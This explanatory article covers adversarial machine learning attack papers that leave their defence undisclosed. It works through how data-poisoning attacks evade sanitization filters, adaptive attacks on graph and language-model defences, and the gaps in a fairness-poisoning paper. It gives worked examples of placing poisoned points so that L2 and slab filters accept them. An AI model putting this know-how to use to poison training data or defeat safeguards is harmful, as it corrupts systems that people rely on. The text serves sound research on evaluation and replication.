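# Undisclosed defences in adversarial machine learning papers and how to reconstruct them from released code

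## What does it mean for an attack paper to leave its defence undisclosed?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A machine learning model is a program that learns its rule from examples, known as training data, so an attacker can target either those examples or the inputs that the finished model judges. A paper on a new attack often reports that it worked against a defended model. An undisclosed defence is one that the paper's experiments used but whose identity or settings the paper does not state, so readers cannot tell from the text exactly what the attack overcame.

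### Poisoning, evasion and the defences against them

A poisoning attack adds or alters training data so that the trained model behaves badly. One of the oldest examples, from 2008, was meant to make spam filters useless. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how the attack used spam stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages associates ordinary words with spam and starts to block genuine mail.

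In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at test time, rather than the training data, so that the model produces a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers put black and white stickers on road signs, causing a model to recognise them incorrectly. They also list stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs among the well-known failures.

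A defence is any step in the data, the training or the model that is meant to weaken an attack, together with its settings. A common defence against poisoning is data sanitization, which removes unusual-looking training points before the model trains. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe the procedure in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The defender first computes a description of normal data from the whole training set. In the simplest case, this is the average point of each class (spam and legitimate mail, for example). An anomaly detector then scores how far each training point is from the description. The defender sets a threshold on the score, usually by choosing what share of the points to discard, and trains the model on the rest. Because the defender doesn't know which points are poisoned, the description is based on both clean and poisoned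 data, and the filter can discard clean points along with poisoned ones.

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) mentions other defences against poisoning. One rejects any training sample that lowers the model's accuracy, and others use a small trusted dataset to guide training. A defender can also train several models and combine their predictions by vote.

Defences against evasion act at other points. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains it on them with their correct labels. This takes extra computing time and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs. Input processing transforms each input before the model reads it, for instance by removing noise. A detector tries to flag altered inputs at test time. Detectors have a poor record, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work that bypassed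 ten detection methods.

### Why a paper on an attack includes a defence

An attack that works on an undefended model may have no effect on a defended one. Koh and colleagues tested existing poisoning attacks against five kinds of data sanitization, and none of the attacks succeeded. Their own attacks, designed to evade the filters, raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% with the filters in place and only 3% poisoned data. A poisoning paper that tests only undefended models therefore leaves open whether its attack would work against a defence.

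The same authors ran each of the five filters separately and credited an attack only with the smallest rise in error it achieved against any of them. Other researchers can apply or dispute this demanding standard because the authors named the five filters and gave their settings.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For example, many evasion attacks follow the model's gradient: the attacker calculates which small change to the input would most increase the model's error, makes that change and repeats. Some defences scramble the gradient, so the calculation gives useless directions and the attack stalls, even though inputs that fool the model still exist. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker who knows about the scrambling can recover a usable gradient by querying the model many times or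 by switching to a different measure of error.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which their creators had already tested with adaptive attacks. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each one must be tuned to its defence, and they read the defences' source code as well as the papers to find weak points. Language models show a similar pattern. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that none of twelve defences withstood strong adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the average success rate of the best attacks on one model rose from 21.7% to 41.8% once the attacker could revise the attack against the defence in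 place.

Most of these warnings address people who publish defences and test them against weak attacks. Attack papers have the opposite problem, because a weak defence, or one poorly suited to the attack, makes the attack look stronger than it is. Readers can judge by how much only if they know what the defence was.

### Four things the text can leave out

In an attack paper, a defence is undisclosed if the reader does not know what it is, even though the simulated attacker may well know its every setting. Security researchers generally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, a rule they call Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets only if the defender can easily replace them and the attacker cannot extract them.

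Carlini and colleagues also ask that every defence paper include a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one a claim of security is often impossible to falsify. A claim that an attack "succeeds despite a defence" has the same problem if the defence is not specified, because finding a filter that stops the attack would not contradict it.

Four different pieces of information can be missing. The sample sentences that follow are invented.

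The most obvious gap is a failure to name the defence, as in a sentence such as "Before training, we removed anomalous points with a standard detector." There is no standard detector, and the five that Koh and colleagues tried include one that scores a point by its distance from the class average, one that uses the distance to its nearest neighbours, and one that measures how badly a model fits it. The algorithm listings in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) contain a symbol instead of a name, "anomaly detector B".

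Authors may also name the method but omit its settings. They may write "We discarded points that lay far from their class average" without stating how far. For sanitization, the key setting is the removal fraction, the share of training points that the defence discards. Koh and colleagues set it at 5% of each class and let the attacker add up to 3% poisoned data, so the filter could in principle remove every poisoned point. If it had discarded only 1%, most of the poisoned points would have remained, however well the detector ranked the data. For evasion, the key setting is the largest alteration that the defence is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack which uses larger alterations may be useful research but does not break the defence. Without that number, a reader cannot tell whether an attack broke the defence or exceeded its limit.

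A paper may also leave unclear where the defence acts. In a poisoning experiment, a researcher can use a filter at two stages. While crafting the attack, the researcher can check the poisoned points after each adjustment and move any that the filter would reject to the nearest position it would accept. This affects only the poisoned points. Afterwards, the researcher can play the defender and run the filter over the entire training set, including the clean points, before training the model. Koh and colleagues did both. Suppose a paper stated only that "all poisoned points satisfy the defence." This would be true even if the researcher used the filter only while crafting the attack and never to clean the training data. It also leaves open whether the filter learned what is normal from clean data or from the poisoned mixture. Similarly, in an evasion experiment, the researcher may have an input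 filter in place during the search for an adversarial example, or add it only when scoring the finished one.

The last detail missing from a sentence like "Our attack also succeeds against a defended classifier" is what the attacker is assumed to know. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the whole system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing about it, with a grey range between. The sentence could describe an attacker who shaped the poison around a known filter or one who beat the filter without ever having seen it, which would be more alarming.

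Koh and colleagues measured how well attacks work when the attacker is wrong about the defender. Their attacker normally knew the test data, the clean training data and the training procedure. When they changed how the defender trained the model without updating the attacker's assumptions, the attacks stayed effective against most of the filters. The exception was the filter that discards points the model fits badly, which now reduced the damage significantly. That filter depends on the trained model, so wrong assumptions about the model also make the attacker wrong about the filter.

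### Three ways to check a result

Researchers can check a published attack by rerunning the original code on the original data, by writing new code from the paper's description alone, or by testing the claim in a new setting, with other data, another type of model or another defence. They usually call these activities "reproducing" or "replicating" the work, but they use the two words inconsistently.

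Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found eight different topics described as reproducibility. They define "adaptability" in a table as the original authors applying the code to new data, but in the running text as a different team doing so. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, used "replicated" and "reproduced" in the opposite senses from other fields until 2020, when it swapped them (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). It did not change the old badges, so a 2019 paper with a "Results Replicated" badge has passed the check that now earns "Results Reproduced". Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, tried to settle the vocabulary and added "corroboration" for work that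 gathers new evidence for the theory behind an experiment.

| What the second team does | Raff and colleagues | ACM until May 2020 | ACM since then | Albertoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the authors' code on the authors' data | reproducibility | replicated | reproduced | reproducibility |
| Writes its own code | replicability | reproduced | replicated | replicability |
| Applies the authors' code to new data | adaptability | no separate term | no separate term | replicability |

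From here on, reproducing a result means rerunning the authors' code on their data, and replicating it means writing new code from the paper. Neither term covers a test in a new setting.

Another team can reproduce an attack paper's results without knowing what the undisclosed defence is if the authors have released working code, because running the code also runs the defence. The team could match every number in the paper and still be unable to name the defence that the attack beat, unless someone read the code closely enough to identify it.

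To replicate a paper that doesn't disclose its defence, a second team has to choose a detector, a removal fraction and where the filter acts, and the paper gives no grounds for these choices. If the results then differ, there are at least three possible explanations: the original result was wrong, the new code has a bug, or the two teams tested different defences. The second team can instead reconstruct the defence by working it out from the code, the cited papers, the reported results and correspondence with the authors. However, this can make the replication less independent. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines an artifact as a digital object that belongs to the study, such as software, a script or a dataset, and ACM reserves "replicated" for results that a second group obtains with artifacts it has developed completely independently. A team that takes the filter from the authors'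 repository gives up part of that independence and copies any mistake the filter contains.

A team can run released code on another dataset without understanding the defence inside it, but will struggle to explain why the attack fails if it does. The attack may depend on something peculiar to the old data, or the filter may behave differently on the new data because its threshold was tuned to the old. A team can also choose and name its own defence and run the attack against that. This gives a sound result about the chosen defence, but neither supports nor undermines the original claim.

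## Why does an attack's result depend on the exact defence?

In data poisoning, the defence is part of the calculation that produces the attack. An attacker who expects a filter searches for the most harmful points that the filter would keep, so changing the filter changes the poisoned points as well as how many survive. Data sanitization is the clearest case because Koh and colleagues described both the defender's and the attacker's procedures mathematically.

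### The filter inside the attacker's problem

Let C be the clean training data and P the poisoned points that the attacker adds. Each training point is a pair (x, y), in which x is a list of numbers (for an email, how often each word occurs) and y is the class, +1 or −1. The defender sees only the mixture of C and P. In this notation, sanitization has four steps:

1. Fit the anomaly detector. A function B takes in the whole training set and returns the detector's parameters, β, such as the two class averages.
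2. Build the feasible set, Fᵦ. A score function s measures how unusual any point is, given β. The feasible set contains every point that scores below the threshold for its class, τ.
3. Discard the training points that lie outside Fᵦ.
4. Train the model on the rest.

The model in these experiments is a linear classifier with a list of weights θ, one for each number in x. It assigns a point to class +1 if the weighted sum θ·x is positive and to class −1 otherwise. Training finds the weights that minimise the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y θ·x), plus a regularisation penalty on large weights. The hinge loss is zero for a point well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily as the point moves towards the boundary and past it.

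The attacker chooses P to make the test error of θ as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

- P contains ε times as many points as C
- β = B(C ∪ P)
- θ is the result of training on (C ∪ P) ∩ Fᵦ

The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and ∩ keeps only the elements in both. The defence appears in the second and third conditions, so changing B, s or τ changes the attacker's problem and its best answer. The fairness attacks of Mehrabi and colleagues reuse this framework, in which B is a placeholder for any fitting function, so their "anomaly detector B" could be any filter of this type.

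Nobody can solve the problem exactly at a realistic size, because every candidate P requires a new training run. Koh and colleagues simplify it by assuming that the defender discards no clean points, requiring every poisoned point to lie inside Fᵦ, usually fitting β to the clean data alone while crafting the attack, and replacing the error rate with a smoother measure of loss. Their influence attack then moves each poisoned point a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, and moves it back into the feasible set if the step took it outside.

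An attack of this kind tends to place its points near the edge of what the filter accepts. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), the attack could place points anywhere in the feasible set, and most of them gathered around a single spot on its boundary. If the boundary had been different, they would have gathered somewhere else.

### Five score functions

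Koh and colleagues tested five defences, which differ in what they compute from the training data and how they score a point. In the table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes, and μ is the average of the class given by the point's label.

| Defence | What the defender computes (β) | Score of a point (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | the class averages μ₊ and μ₋ | ‖x − μ‖, the straight-line distance from x to μ |
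| Slab | the class averages μ₊ and μ₋ | the absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ) |
| Loss | a preliminary model θ₀, trained on all the data without filtering | the loss of θ₀ on the point, here max(0, 1 − y θ₀·x) |
| SVD | V, the k main directions of the data | ‖x − VVᵀx‖, the length of the part of x outside those directions |
| k-nearest-neighbour | the whole training set | the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour |

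The L2 defence treats every direction alike. The slab defence measures only along the line that joins the two class averages, assuming that this is the direction that matters for telling the classes apart. The loss defence learns the relevant direction from the data instead. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard method for finding the few directions that account for most of a dataset. The nearest-neighbour and SVD defences each have a setting, k, besides the threshold. The experiments used k = 5 for the nearest-neighbour filter and, for SVD, the smallest k that left a normalised approximation error of 0.05.

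The filters also differ in how easily a few poisoned points can influence them. The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to fool, because an attacker can place several poisoned points close together so that each has near neighbours and looks normal, however far the group lies from the rest of the data. Clusters also help against the SVD defence, whose main directions may shift towards them, and against the loss defence, because fitting a group lowers the preliminary model's training loss more than fitting a single point. They don't work against the L2 and slab defences, because a small share of the data cannot move a class average far, and the L2 filter removes any point distant enough to do so alone.

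Clustering the poisoned points barely weakens an attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of linear classifier, an attacker who can induce a model with many different poisoned points can induce the same model with copies of just two, one in each class. The proof assumes that the feasible set stays fixed and is convex for each class, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it.

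### Two poisoned points, worked by hand

Suppose the class averages are fixed at μ₊ = (2, 0) and μ₋ = (−2, 0). The attacker adds two points labelled +1, (2, 6) and (−1, 0). The L2 defence removes points that score 4 or more, and the slab defence removes points that score 8 or more.

The point (2, 6) differs from its class average by (0, 6), so its L2 score is 6. Its slab score is 4 × 0 + 0 × 6 = 0, because μ₊ − μ₋ is (4, 0) and none of the point's distance from its class average lies along the line between the two averages.

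The point (−1, 0) differs from its class average by (−3, 0), so its L2 score is 3 and its slab score is |4 × (−3) + 0 × 0| = 12. It is fairly close to its class average but lies on the other class's side of the midpoint.

Of these two points, the L2 defence therefore removes only (2, 6), and the slab defence removes only (−1, 0). A defender who uses both defences removes both points. In an attack paper, the claim "our poisoned points pass data sanitization" could be right or wrong about either point, depending on the filter used.

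The other three defences differ in a similar way. Suppose that the preliminary model has weights (1, 0) and that the clean data vary almost entirely in the horizontal direction, so SVD keeps only that direction. The loss scores are then 0 for (2, 6) and 2 for (−1, 0), which puts the points in the same order as the slab defence. The SVD scores are 6 and 0, the same order as L2. The nearest-neighbour filter would probably catch a lone point at (2, 6), but six copies of it would each score 0. Whether the filter catches (−1, 0) depends on whether neighbours from the other class count, which the published formula doesn't specify. If they do, the point looks ordinary because it is near the negative class.

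A programmer rebuilding the slab defence could also mistake its score for a plain distance. The formula multiplies the distance along the line by the gap between the averages, which is 4 here. Using plain distance with the same threshold of 8 would give scores of 0 and 3 and remove neither point. The mistake would not affect which points are removed if the threshold came from a removal fraction, since the order of the points within a class stays the same.

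### One name, several filters

A defence's name may not be enough to determine an attack's result. Steinhardt et al. and Koh et al. have the same three authors, and both papers use the L2 and slab defences (the earlier paper calls L2 the "sphere" defence), but their filters differ in three ways.

An attack's result depends partly on the fraction of data the defence removes. The 2017 paper illustrates its defences with thresholds that remove 30% of the data, while the 2018 experiments remove 5% of each class. If the clean points of a class follow a bell curve along the slab's line, removing 30% keeps the points within about 1.04 standard deviations of the average, and removing 5% keeps those within 1.96, which gives an attacker nearly twice as much room.

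The papers also combine the filters differently. Steinhardt and colleagues apply sphere and slab together, so a point must pass both. Koh and colleagues run each defence alone, although they design their attacks to pass several at once. In the example above, one of the two poisoned points gets through when a filter runs alone, but neither does when both filters are applied.

The third difference, which can matter most, is the data from which the defender computes the class averages. In its main experiments, the 2017 paper uses the averages of the true distribution. No real defender knows these, so the paper calls this version an oracle and uses it to find out how well such a filter could work at best. In the 2018 paper, the defender computes the averages from the clean and poisoned data together.

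Steinhardt and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST-1-7, a set of images of handwritten ones and sevens, with poisoned data equal to 30% of the clean data. When the filters used the true averages, none of the attacks they tried pushed the test error above 4%. When the filters used averages from the poisoned data, an attack designed to exploit this raised the error to 40%. On Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, the error was at most 4% with the true averages and reached 22% with averages from the poisoned data. If a paper reported only "sphere and slab defences, 30% poison", readers could not tell whether to expect a nearly harmless attack or a severely damaging one.

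In the hand example, suppose each class has 90 clean points and the attacker adds 30 copies of (−1, 4), labelled +1. Measured from the true averages, this point has an L2 score of 5 and a slab score of 12, so both filters remove it. But if the defender computes the averages from the mixture, the 30 copies pull the positive average from (2, 0) to (1.25, 1). This brings the point closer to its class average and tilts the line between the two averages, so the L2 score falls to 3.75 and the slab score to about 4.3. Both scores are now below the unchanged thresholds of 4 and 8, so the filters keep all 30 copies.

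With only 5 copies, about 3% of the clean data, the positive average barely moves. The scores are about 4.7 and 10.1, and both filters still remove the poison.

In the experiments, the source of the averages mattered much less when there was little poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish as resilient using averages from the poisoned data, as long as the poison was at most 5%. Koh and colleagues compared an attack that tracks the shifting averages with one that ignores the shift. At 3% poison, on a set of emails, tracking the shift raised the error by only a few percentage points more. At 30%, on MNIST-1-7, the attack that ignored the shift raised the error by 1.1 percentage points and the one that tracked it by 7.5. If a paper doesn't say where the averages came from, the omission is probably minor at 3% poison but could hide most of the result at 30%.

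### How much error each filter lets through

Koh and colleagues ran their main experiments on two text datasets. Enron has 4,137 training emails, which the model classifies as spam or legitimate, and IMDB has 25,000 film reviews, which it classifies as positive or negative. For each of their three attacks, the table gives the test error at 3% poison and 5% removal, against whichever of the five filters kept that error lowest.

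| Attack | Enron (3% error without poison) | IMDB (12% error without poison) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% |

The KKT and min-max attacks first choose "decoy" weights, a bad model that the attacker wants the defender to learn, and then look for poisoned points that steer training towards it. (KKT refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which an optimal solution must satisfy.) The decoy is especially useful against the loss defence, because the attacker knows roughly which model the defender will learn and can pick points on which that model has a low loss.

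Older attacks did much worse against the same filters. In the 2021 journal version of the paper, Koh and colleagues tested a basic form of the influence attack. It was equivalent to earlier gradient attacks, except that it kept its points inside the L2 and slab limits. It could not raise the Enron error above 11% when the defender used the loss or SVD filter. Its poisoned points were scattered, and those two filters caught many of them. A basic version of the min-max attack, without the decoy, reached only 10.0% error against the loss defence. An attack that could change only the labels of existing emails raised the error by about 2 percentage points, even though it faced only the L2 defence.

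The SVD filter helped to stop the scattered attack but was useless against the clustered ones. In tests against the paper's own influence attack, the SVD and nearest-neighbour filters added little protection. A filter's strength therefore depends on the attack it faces. If a paper tested a clustered attack against the nearest-neighbour filter and reported only that the attack "survives anomaly detection", the claim would be true, but readers would learn almost nothing from it.

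The L2 and slab defences mattered more. Without the L2 defence, an attacker could place points arbitrarily far away and change the model at will. The slab defence lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, which matters most where the error is low. With 1% poison, the influence attack reached 8% error on Dogfish without the slab defence and 5% with it. On MNIST-1-7, it reached 4% error without the slab defence and had no appreciable effect with it.

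Some parts of these attacks are needed only because of how one filter is calculated. Word counts must be whole numbers, but the search for poisoned points produces fractions, so the attacker randomly rounds them up or down. Rounding keeps the average count the same but increases the expected distance from the class average. If a word has an average count of 0 in its class and the attack assigns it a count of 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the squared distance before rounding and an average of 0.5 after, since the rounded count is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Over thousands of words, the excess can push a point past the L2 threshold. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the L2 limit in the attacker's calculation with one that allows for rounding, which would not be needed for this purpose against a defender who used only the slab filter. Without this refinement, their attack caused a few percentage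 points less error.

The gap between the min-max and influence attacks also depends on the defender's regularisation strength, which few readers would think of as part of the defence. It was 0.09 in the main experiments, and the attacker knew this value. When it was reduced to 0.009 without adjusting the attacks, the min-max attack still caused 22% error against the L2 defence, but the influence attack fell below 10%. The L2 filter still removed exactly the same points, since its scores don't depend on the model, so the difference came entirely from how the defender trained on the remaining data. A replicator who rebuilt the filter perfectly but guessed the regularisation could therefore find one published attack nearly as strong as reported and another much weaker.

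The result also depends on the dataset, because a well-specified filter can be strong on one and weak on another. The oracle filters of Steinhardt and colleagues were very effective on MNIST-1-7, but on IMDB an attack with 3% poison still raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. Each irrelevant word enlarges the feasible set without moving the classes further apart, so the attacker has more ways to construct poison that passes the filter.

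### Defences for graph models

The same dependence appears outside data sanitization, and for evasion as well as poisoning. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) studies models that classify items in a network using the links between them. A typical task is to predict a scientific paper's subject from its words and the papers it cites or is cited by. An attacker adds or deletes links, either before training (poisoning) or afterwards (evasion).

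"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, mostly the most cited in each category, before running any experiments. It tested each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed against that specific defence, and with non-adaptive attacks, which were the usual test in this field. A non-adaptive attack calculates changes to the graph using an ordinary undefended model, then applies them to the defended one. To compare the two kinds of attack, the paper measured how accuracy declines as the attacker changes more links, and summarised the curve in one number.

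The adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended model, and most of the others made little difference. The worst failure was SVD-GCN, which replaces the network with a simplified version built from its main directions. On one of the two datasets, its accuracy fell below 24% when the attacker could change only 2% of the links.

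These results also show how much the best attack varies with the defence. When the attack built for each model was tried on all the others, the most damaging attack on a model was the one designed for it in 15 of 16 cases. The attacks also differed in how they changed links. Adding links to items that already had many helped against SVD-GCN, while deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC.

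One of the seven, Jaccard-GCN, closely resembles data sanitization. Before training, it removes every link between two items whose features are less similar than a set threshold. An attacker who knows the rule can choose links that pass it, just as a poisoner stays inside the feasible set, and a first working attack took about half an hour to build. The first attack on SVD-GCN took three days. SVD-GCN also shares a name with the SVD defence of Koh and colleagues, but SVD-GCN simplifies a network while their defence discards training points, so "we used an SVD defence" would be ambiguous even between these two papers.

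Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered networks as a minimum test for new defences and warned that passing it proves little. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the test had left out the networks made specifically to defeat it.

Settings mattered here too, because many of the defences performed poorly with the ones their creators supplied. The evaluators therefore retuned them to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on unaltered data, which made the comparison behind the 40% figure generous to the defences. The figure rests mainly on two small datasets, and the defences ranked differently on each. GRAND looked like a good choice on one but was weaker on the other. A stronger attack could lower the robustness estimates further, because an attack gives only an upper bound on a defence's robustness.

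Mujkanovic and colleagues also had to infer details that some papers left out. Some did not state whether they had evaluated their defence against poisoning or evasion, or whether the attacker targeted single items or the whole test set. Others named the attack algorithm, projected gradient descent, but not the model they ran it against. The team concluded that the attacks in these papers had almost certainly been computed on an undefended stand-in and then applied to the defence. Running the same algorithm directly against the defence would have been an adaptive attack, though possibly a weak one.

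## Which defence did the fairness-poisoning paper leave out, and what did its replicators find?

Mehrabi and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, designed poisoning attacks that make a model treat men and women differently. Most earlier attacks only tried to make a model inaccurate. Both algorithms in their paper, which appeared at the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), use an "anomaly detector B". They never identify B in the text, but the sample commands for their released code include a slab option. Three teams later tried to replicate the work. One of them used the L2 and slab defences as B, which is the clearest answer the replications offer. The teams reached different verdicts on the paper, but the missing defence is only one of several gaps that could explain why.

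### What the attacks try to change

Mehrabi and colleagues imagine two kinds of attacker. One wants to discredit a government agency's model by making it look unfair. The other profits from biased decisions, such as loan decisions, and wants any drop in accuracy to go unnoticed.

The authors divide people into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group and measure unfairness in two ways. The statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap between the groups in how often the model predicts +1. The equality of opportunity difference (EOD) is the same gap among people whose true label is +1. Both are absolute values, so they show the size of the gap but not which group it favours.

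Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the SPD is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If 50 people in each group would repay, and the model approves 40 of those men and 35 of those women, the EOD is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

The experiments used three datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute and 80% of each dataset for training:

- German Credit has 20 attributes per person, and the model predicts whether the person is a good or bad credit risk.
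- COMPAS describes defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model uses eight features, including age, race and prior offences, to predict whether someone will commit another crime within two years.
- Drug Consumption contains personality scores and personal details, and the model predicts whether someone has ever taken cocaine.

### The influence attack on fairness

This attack adapts the influence attack of Koh and colleagues. Mehrabi and colleagues kept the procedure and changed the loss. The attacker now maximises

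L_adv = ℓ_acc + λ ℓ_fairness, where ℓ_fairness = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ).

The term ℓ_acc is the ordinary hinge loss. In the fairness term, zᵢ encodes person i's gender as a number, z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, and d(xᵢ) is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the +1 side. The sum is the covariance between gender and the model's output. The attack maximizes this covariance, which Zafar and colleagues kept small in 2015 to train fair classifiers.

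For example, if two men are coded as 1 and two women as 0, z̄ is 0.5. If the men lie at distances 2 and 1 and the women at −1 and 0, the covariance is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Moving each man one unit up and each woman one unit down doubles the covariance to 1.

The parameter λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to unfairness relative to error. At λ = 0, only the accuracy term remains. The main experiments used λ = 1.

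The attack then works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point from the advantaged group to carry the label +1 and one from the disadvantaged group to carry −1.
2. Copy the two points until there are ε times as many poisoned points as clean ones.
3. Fit the anomaly detector B to the clean and poisoned data together, which gives the feasible set (the points that the defence would accept).
4. Train the model on all the data.
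5. Move each of the two points a small step in the direction that most increases L_adv on the test data.
6. If a point has left the feasible set, move it to the nearest position inside.
7. Update the copies, fit B again and return to step 4.

Step 5 needs an estimate of how the trained model would change if a poisoned point moved. The update is

x̃ ← x̃ − η gᵀH⁻¹ (∂²ℓ / ∂θ∂x̃),

where g is the gradient of L_adv with respect to the model's weights θ, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and η is the step size. The last factor measures how a small shift in the point changes its pull on the weights. Multiplying the three together estimates the effect on the test data without retraining the model for every possible move.

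### The anchoring attacks

The anchoring attack needs no gradients, so it runs much faster. The attacker chooses targets from the clean data and places poisoned points beside each one, with the same gender and the opposite label. Targets in the advantaged group are labelled −1 and those in the disadvantaged group +1, so the poisoned points add +1 labels to the advantaged group and −1 labels to the disadvantaged group. Fitting these points shifts the model's decision boundary, so it predicts +1 more often for the advantaged group and −1 more often for the disadvantaged group.

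In the random version, the attacker draws the targets at random. In the non-random version, the attacker counts how many people of the same gender and label lie within a distance σ of each candidate, and picks the candidate with the most neighbours. Corrupting a crowded area should affect more people, although the authors note that it may also take more poisoned data.

A second distance, τ, limits how far the poisoned points can be from their target. Mehrabi and colleagues set it to zero, so each poisoned point starts as an exact copy of a real person's record with the label reversed. The algorithm then fits B to the mixture and moves every poisoned point to the nearest position in the feasible set. If the filter rejects a copy, this step moves it away from its target.

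The fairness-poisoning paper compares its attacks with Koh and colleagues' original influence attack and with an earlier fairness attack by Solans, Biggio and Castillo. It takes only the loss function from the latter and runs it inside its own influence procedure, so the comparison is between two losses rather than two complete attacks. The results, presented as plots, show that Koh and colleagues' attack severely damaged accuracy but had little effect on fairness, while the influence attack on fairness harmed fairness the most. The anchoring attacks beat the Solans loss in most cases. Raising λ made the influence attack more harmful to fairness, most clearly when ε was 1 (one poisoned point for every clean one).

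### Where the missing defence enters

The attack algorithms use detector B whenever they compute a feasible set. Mehrabi and colleagues cite Koh and colleagues for the idea of such a set, but Koh and colleagues tested five filters, so the citation doesn't show which one Mehrabi and colleagues used. The text also doesn't include a threshold or a removal fraction.

The choice of defence matters a great deal for the anchoring attack, because some filters are designed to catch points copied from one class and given the other class's label. In the earlier hand-worked example, the class averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the L2 threshold is 4 and the slab threshold is 8. If an attacker copies a negative point at (−1.5, 0) and labels it +1, the copy is 3.5 units from the positive average, so the L2 defence accepts it. Its slab score is 4 × 3.5 = 14, so the slab defence rejects it. The nearest position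 that the slab defence allows is (0, 0), midway between the class averages. The poisoned point would then be 1.5 units from its target instead of on top of it, and would have less influence on the target's label.

That calculation uses averages from clean data. Mehrabi and colleagues' two algorithms instead fit B to the clean and poisoned data together, and the influence attack refits it after every round. Koh and colleagues found that the source of the averages made little difference in their test at 3% poison, but Mehrabi and colleagues used values of ε up to 1.

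Suppose the two classes in the example are the same size, and the attacker also places negative poison at (1.5, 0). At ε = 0.1, the class averages move only to about 1.68 and −1.68 on the horizontal axis. The positive poison has a slab score of about 10.7, so the filter still rejects it. At ε = 1, the averages move to 0.25 and −0.25, and the score falls to about 0.9. If the thresholds haven't changed, the slab defence accepts every poisoned point where the attacker put it.

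Setting the threshold to remove a fixed fraction of points wouldn't help much at ε = 1. Half of each class is poison, so the class average lies midway between the typical clean point and the poison, and the filter scores both as equally unusual. Even at ε = 0.1, poison makes up about 9% of the training data, so a filter that discards 5% of each class can't remove all of it.

The paper also leaves open whether the defender removes any clean points. In Koh and colleagues' formulation, the defender trains only on what the filter keeps:

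θ̂ = argmin L(θ; (C ∪ P) ∩ Fᵦ).

Equation (1) of Mehrabi and colleagues requires only the poisoned points to lie inside the set. In the notation used here, its training step is

θ̂ = argmin L(θ; C ∪ P).

Read literally, this equation means the defender trains on every clean point, however unusual, and the two algorithms train in the same way. But the accompanying text describes the feasible set as what "the defender considers as sanitized data to train its model", which suggests the defender filters all the data, including the clean points.

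Both descriptions could be correct, because equation (1) may describe only the simplified version of the attacker's problem that Koh and colleagues used. That version also leaves clean points unfiltered, though Koh and colleagues filtered them in their tests. A replicator still has to decide whether to filter the training data before measuring the results.

This decision can affect fairness even without an attack. A filter that removes unusual people may remove more women than men, for example if the dataset contains fewer women and the class average therefore resembles the men. The model would learn from a different mix of people, which could raise or lower its SPD. To separate the effect of the poison from that of the filter, a study would need to report the fairness of a filtered model trained without poison.

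Mehrabi and colleagues don't claim to have beaten any particular defence. They write that the feasible set helps poisoned points blend in with natural data, and they leave for future work the question of whether existing defences against accuracy attacks also work against fairness attacks. Their B is therefore mainly a part of the attack that limits where the poisoned points can go. Omitting it is less misleading than claiming without support to have defeated a defence, but the gap is no easier for a replicator to fill, because neither algorithm can run without a B.

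### Other details that a replicator has to guess

The defence accounts for three of the gaps in the paper's text. The table lists them with four others that could change the results.

| Detail | What the paper provides | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of B | a symbol | where the attacker can place poison |
| Removal fraction | no value | how unusual the poison can be |
| Filtering of clean data | an equation and a description that point different ways | which real people the model learns from |
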